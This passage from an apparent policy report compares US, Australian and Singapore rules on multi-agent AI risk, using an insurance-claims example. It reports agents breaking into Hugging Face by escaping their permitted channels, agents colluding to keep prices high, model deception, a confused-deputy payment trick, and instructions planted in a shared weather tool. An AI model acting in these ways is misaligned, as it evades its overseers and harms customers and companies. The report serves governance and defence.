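The law's reference to "a frontier model" is a smaller obstacle, because hundreds of copies are still one model. When several developers' models cause a disaster together, each model only has to contribute materially. This standard is broader than Meta's test of whether its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. But a developer whose model ran 1% of the agents could argue that its contribution was not material.

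New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to come through a weapon of mass destruction, or through AI conduct that would be a crime under the state's penal law if a person did it. The definition did not limit the harm to a single incident, so the 20 million thefts could have counted. High prices would not have counted, because New York's ban on price fixing is in its business law rather than its penal law.

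New York has since amended the Act to bring it closer to California's. To the extent that the amended Act adopts California's single-incident limit, it also excludes harm that builds up gradually. Illinois' SB 315 is also aimed at frontier developers, and how far it covers groups of agents likewise depends on whether the harm must come from one incident and which acts count as causing it.

### The case for regulating the developer

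How the EU's rules apply depends largely on each company's role and on whether connected agents count as one system, while the state laws focus on the developer. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for focusing on the developer in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that rules should depend more on the company's characteristics than on those of a particular model.

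California's definition covers the development, storage, use and deployment of a frontier model, and the largest developers must address the risks of internal use in their frameworks. Groups of agents inside a developer are therefore covered whether 1,200 agents in an evaluation count as one system or 1,200, and whether or not their model is on sale. The EU's exemption for research leaves more doubt about such a case.

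Gardhouse and colleagues object that the AI Act has companies assess risks at a fixed point. A law that applies to the developer also partly addresses this objection, since the developer can revise its framework as its agents change.

California's law still depends on classification, however. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above the compute threshold, so a firm that builds a powerful team from smaller models may fall outside the law, as it may in the EU. The state laws also avoid some of the EU's hardest questions because they cover much less. For example, a retailer whose three recruitment agents treat applicants unfairly has to work out its role under the AI Act, but it doesn't face that question under SB 53 because it doesn't train frontier models and unfair hiring is not a catastrophe as the law defines it.

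### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
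- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* refer to each company's models and do not mention interacting agents. One commitment is that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which would cover a breach by 700 agents as well as by one. The commitments cover price collusion and miscoordination only if the general promise that the technology will behave "as intended" is read to include them.

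The audits may not fill this gap. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. If a company has no control for what its agents do together, the auditor can truthfully report that every existing control works. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method, though the companies agree to meet regularly to develop standards. They could use those meetings to arrange tests of rival developers' agents.

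### Federal and state answers to the five questions

1. NIST names multi-agent systems as a use case and asked the public about threats specific to them. Its October practices cover incidents that involve several agents. It doesn't name miscoordination or market collusion as risks to manage. California's law doesn't name interaction at all, though a group that evades its developer's control could fall under it.

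2. Neither NIST nor the White House accord sets a threshold for a group of agents. California leaves thresholds to developers, but it can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. A developer that wrote a limit for groups of agents into its framework would therefore turn it into an enforceable duty.

3. CAISI appears to have published no multi-agent evaluation, and its silence about recent tests makes it hard to know more. California requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to run several agents together.

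4. The October practices recommend monitoring during training and evaluation, which is where the Hugging Face breach began, but they are voluntary. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so a developer could dispute whether it had to report a breach like the one in July.

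5. NIST's identity principles could help to establish whose agent did what, but they don't decide who pays. California holds each frontier developer to its own duties and doesn't divide responsibility among several. A company that connects other developers' agents has no duties under SB 53 unless it is a frontier developer itself.

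## Australia's and Singapore's guidance on multi-agent systems

Australia and Singapore have guidance for organisations that use AI agents, such as insurers, banks and shops. It covers how groups of agents fail in more detail than most rules for AI developers do, but it is voluntary.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which houses the country's AI Safety Institute, funded two reports by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues examined agents that all work for one organisation. Their August 2026 report also covers agents that belong to different organisations.

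### Failures under one owner

An organisation that configures every agent and sets all their goals might expect few surprises. The 2025 report lists six ways in which such a group can still fail:

- *Cascading reliability failures*: one agent makes a mistake, and others accept it and build on it.
- *Communication failures*: agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in loops of conversation.
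- *Monoculture collapse*: agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- *Conformity bias*: agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently.
- *Deficient theory of mind*: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, wants or will do.
- *Mixed motives*: agents pursue goals that make sense separately but lead to a bad result for their owner.

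The list mostly concerns agents that are not capable enough for their tasks. In 2025, Reid and colleagues thought that most risks to organisations came from unreliable models rather than from models capable of strategic deception. That view is probably still a good starting point for a company that uses agents to process invoices. It fits AI developers less well, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later were dangerous because they were so capable.

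The 2025 report recommends testing in stages, starting with a simulation, where mistakes do no harm, and gradually introducing the agents to real work. The 2026 report describes the early stages as a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions. Testers add agents and realism as they come to trust the controls. They also cause faults on purpose, for instance by delaying a reply or making one agent unavailable, and record whether the group contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. Monitoring continues once the agents are in use.

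At each stage, the organisation has to ask whether its tests are valid, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure, give consistent results and match what happens in practice. A simulated insurance claim may include a sharp photograph and a complete form, while a real customer may send a blurred picture and forget the policy number. Reid and colleagues don't expect any one method to be sufficient, so they recommend combining simulations with records of real behaviour, comparisons with a suitable baseline and attacks by testers.

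### Three tiers of governance

In 2026, Reid and colleagues sorted deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. They call the three settings described earlier *singular governance* (one organisation), *federated governance* (several organisations under shared rules) and *open environments* (no shared rules). The risks accumulate, so agents on the open internet can fail in all the ways that agents inside one company can.

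An organisation can impose controls only where it has the authority to do so. An insurer can order its own agents to use a standard form, but it would take something like a contract or a platform's terms to require the same of a repair company's agents. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can require it.

The report mentions insurance-claims agents at each tier. The table and the invented details that follow trace one such agent through all three.

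| Tier | Agents that the claims agent meets | What the insurer can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The insurer's own assessment and payment agents | Set message formats, permissions and logging for every agent | Models whose reasoning people can read, and reports of other companies' failures |
| Federated | Repair companies' agents on a shared platform | Restrict and monitor its own agents | Common definitions, linked records and joint tests |
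| Open | Customers' personal agents and strangers' agents | Limit what its agent accepts and pays | Public identity systems and monitoring across many organisations |

#### Claims inside one insurer

An insurer might use several agents to handle a claim for a storm-damaged roof. A claims agent reads the customer's documents, an assessment agent decides how much to pay, and a payment agent sends the money. The main risk factors are that agents pass free text and delegate work to one another, and that they share the blind spots of a common model. The system may also lack a check of the final result against the original task, and agents may work too fast for people to review their work.

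As an example of a cascading reliability failure, suppose the claims agent misreads the date of the damage in 300 of 10,000 claims (3%). If the assessment and payment agents each catch one in ten of the errors that reach them, 243 errors (300 × 0.9 × 0.9) still reach the customer. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors made by earlier agents.

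A structured handoff helps by having the claims agent fill in fixed fields, such as the policy number, incident date and amount, instead of writing a paragraph. An empty field then stops the process, but a wrong date can still look valid, so the insurer also needs to check the payment against the customer's original documents. The report also recommends using different models at different stages and saving checkpoints that staff can return to.

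Using different models does not guarantee that agents will catch each other's errors, as the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, showed in 2025. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

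Another failure is the "confused deputy", in which an agent that lacks permission for an action gets an agent that has permission to take it. The claims agent can't make payments, but it could send the payment agent a message that a manager has approved $40,000. Language models tend to accept such messages. The payment agent should therefore check the approval itself at the moment of payment, and an agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs.

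Some problems remain even though the insurer controls everything. Thorough testing can become too expensive, partly because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run. Risk assessors also usually approve a defined list of activities, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have. Reid and colleagues suggest that assessors could approve each of the agent's plans, or let it build a record as an apprentice does, though nobody can hold an agent accountable as they could an apprentice.

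Other open problems depend on people outside the insurer. Developers may train models in ways that make the models' written reasoning harder to read, which would deprive overseers of one of their best tools. Companies also rarely publish the subtle failures they find internally, so others have to rediscover them.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also started out under singular governance. The report treats an agent's escape from its permitted channels as a federated risk, in which an outsider typically lures the agent away, but these agents escaped on their own. A company that used the tiers as a checklist might therefore not look for this failure until it began working with other companies.

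#### Claims on a shared platform

The insurer now joins a platform where repair companies' agents offer to fix roofs. All the companies sign an agreement and use the platform's technical systems. The new risk factors are that the companies want partly different things, they may use the same word to mean different things, and none can inspect another's agents. Once an agent has committed its company to a deal, the company can't reverse it alone.

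Suppose the claims agent marks a job "authorised", meaning that the repairer may inspect the roof and quote a price. The repairer's agent takes this as permission to start work. A structured form doesn't prevent this misunderstanding, because both agents use the right field. The platform can define the word for everyone and decide in advance how to settle disputes about it, but the insurer can't impose its own definition.

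An agent can also make a deal that its owner hasn't approved. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it commits the company to more than $10,000. The claims agent could overspend on a roof in the same way. The insurer could require the agent to recheck its limit or get a person's approval before any large commitment. A cooling-off period would give the insurer more time to intervene, but the platform would have to provide one, and a customer with a hole in the roof would wait longer.

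The report recommends that the platform's agreement make some controls compulsory, because companies can profit from their agents' failures. If the repairers' agents learn to keep quotes high, every repairer earns more and the insurers pay more, so the repairers have little reason to look for the problem. The agreement could therefore require all of them to monitor their agents and share the results, while the platform checks for prices that rise together.

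Joint testing is an open problem at this tier. The insurer can't accurately simulate agents it can't inspect. It could test its claims agent against stand-ins, such as copies of that agent, but the results would depend on its guesses about how the repairers' agents work. Reid and colleagues want standing test environments where several companies can enter their agents and observe them over long periods. Incompatible technical standards also make joint testing harder, and no institution is clearly responsible for making different vendors' agent identity systems work together.

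#### Claims from strangers' agents

Next, a customer lets a personal agent submit the claim, so the claims agent deals with an agent that the insurer doesn't govern. The report is slightly inconsistent, because it describes entering a tier as an organisation's decision but also warns that a customer's agent can bring federated or open risks into a system that seemed internal. The warning is the better guide, since the insurer may not know which customers use agents.

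The insurer may be unable to find out who owns the other agent, what its goal is, or even whether it is an AI system. No central body can set rules for everyone, and agents may be able to manipulate the public systems meant to verify them.

Reid and colleagues describe two responses. The insurer can restrict its agent, for example by letting it only extract facts from documents and follow a fixed procedure. It can instead deploy a more flexible agent that relies on voluntary public systems for identity and reputation, most of which are immature. The restricted agent seems the obvious choice for a claims department for now.

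Even a narrow agent may depend on shared tools. An insurer's agent, for example, might use a public weather service to confirm a storm, and an attacker could alter the service so that its answers also contain an instruction to forward the customer's file. The same instruction could reach agents at dozens of companies that have no dealings with one another. The insurer can treat the answers as untrusted, remove anything that looks like an instruction and restrict where files can go. Tool publishers can sign their releases so that agents can verify where a tool came from, though a signature is little help if the publisher is the attacker.

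Such attacks already exist. The report cites a risk assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on the agent network Moltbook. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

In a "Sybil attack", one party pretends to be many. If the insurer automatically pays claims of up to $500, an agent could submit 400 claims for $450 under different names and collect $180,000. Each claim would look ordinary. A limit of $30,000 a day on automatic payments would contain the loss but also delay genuine claims after a storm. The report recommends hard limits on what an agent can do in a given time and acknowledges that choosing the right level is difficult.

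Most of what is missing at this tier requires collective action. Researchers have proposed mapping which agents influence which others in order to detect dangerous abilities that no single agent has, but nobody has built the infrastructure to do this on the open internet. Reputation systems may rely on agents' reports about one another, which they could falsify. Agents are also writing more of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite UK AISI work in which the share of one common type of tool server with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. But they acknowledge that nobody has observed agents capturing or reshaping shared infrastructure at scale, so this part of their analysis is much more speculative than the rest.

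### The limits of the Australian guidance

The 2026 report makes no policy recommendations and sets no thresholds. It offers a selection of controls without prescribing any, because a level of failure that is tolerable when an agent books meetings may be unacceptable when it pays claims. The report could help an insurer see that it needs a limit on automatic payments, but not decide whether a $30,000 limit is safe.

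The report draws on other people's experiments and on consultations with companies, and includes no model testing of its own. It also excludes cases where people deliberately break rules they have agreed to. This is a significant omission for markets, where a company may be happy to let its agents collude. According to its disclaimer, the report does not commit the Australian government to any course of action.

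### What Singapore asks of organisations

Singapore's government launched its own framework on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official announcement, describes it as guidance on deploying agents responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

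Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version added a section on multi-agent risks, which names miscoordination, conflict and collusion and refers to the 2025 Gradient Institute report. In its example of conflict, a customer-service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. IMDA is cautious about how far groups of agents create new kinds of risk, and notes that researchers are still studying this.

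The framework asks an organisation to treat complex interaction among agents as a reason to rate a project as riskier. Every agent should have a traceable identity, recorded in one central system. Agents should exchange structured messages instead of free text and share as little memory as possible. The organisation should review changes to any agent, because changing one can affect others. It should also release agents gradually and monitor them.

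When a supplier provides the agents, the organisation should divide responsibilities by contract and ask what the agents can do and how they handle data. If the supplier can't offer adequate security or records, the organisation should consider a different product or give the agents less access.

The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of the framework's case studies, goes further and by default confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's own systems. MSD gives up some automation but doesn't have to predict how all its suppliers' agents will interact.

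Singapore's framework is more practical than the Australian reports for a company deciding what to do next, because it describes how named companies divide permissions and approvals. The 2026 Australian report is more useful for problems that one company can't solve alone, because it identifies who would have to act.

### Can deployers make up for tests that developers don't run?

Organisations that use agents have some advantages as testers. They know which agents will work together and with what tools and permissions, which matters because the same model can behave well in one group of agents and badly in another. An AI developer can't test its model in every insurer's claims process, for example. An insurer can also add safeguards that work whatever the model does, such as a limit on payments.

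But an insurer can't retrain a model that trusts other agents too readily. Unlike UK AISI, it usually can't examine the model without its filters, and it may not know which models other companies use. If most insurers' agents run on the same model, each insurer might test its own system carefully without discovering that all the systems would fail together.

Testers who can gather many results are also more likely to find rare failures. Suppose a flaw in a model causes a group of agents to fail in one run out of 10,000. An insurer that performs 1,000 independent test runs has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Fifty insurers that each perform 1,000 runs have a combined chance of about 99.3%, but the others benefit only if the insurer that finds the failure reports it. A developer could perform all 50,000 runs itself and correct the model for everyone, provided the failure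 also occurs in its test environment.

Guidance for deployers therefore can't replace developers' tests, though it can make them more useful. A developer could test how readily its model accepts false claims of authority from other agents, and publish the result. An insurer using the model could then concentrate on its own arrangement of agents. This division of labour doesn't work for agents that a developer runs internally, because the developer is also the deployer and no outside customer will repeat the test.

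The guidance also depends on organisations' willingness to use it. When Singapore launched its framework, Computer Weekly reported that IMDA was working on guidelines for testing applications built with agents. These could help willing companies test better.

### Australia's and Singapore's answers to the five questions

1. Both countries' guidance names interaction between agents as a risk. The Australian reports cover correlated failure as well as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Singapore's framework has named miscoordination, conflict and collusion since May 2026.

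2. Neither sets a threshold for a group of agents. The Australian report leaves the decision to deploy to each organisation. Singapore's framework recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and asks organisations to judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

3. The Australian reports recommend testing the whole group, and the 2026 report adds joint tests between organisations. Singapore's framework recommends testing agents before use and warns that tests of individual agents can't predict everything a group will do. These are recommendations to organisations, and neither document reports multi-agent evaluations by a government body.

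4. Both recommend monitoring agents in use. The Australian report also explains why each organisation's monitoring can miss a pattern that spans several organisations, and suggests that shared platforms look for such patterns. An AI developer could apply the same advice to agents that it uses internally, but nothing in the guidance obliges it to.

5. The Australian report identifies who is able to act on each risk, which is not the same as deciding who must pay for the harm. It wants an identifiable party to answer for every agent. Singapore's framework holds organisations accountable for the agents they deploy and advises them to settle suppliers' obligations by contract. If an insurer's agent and a stranger's agent cause harm together, neither document divides the responsibility between their owners.
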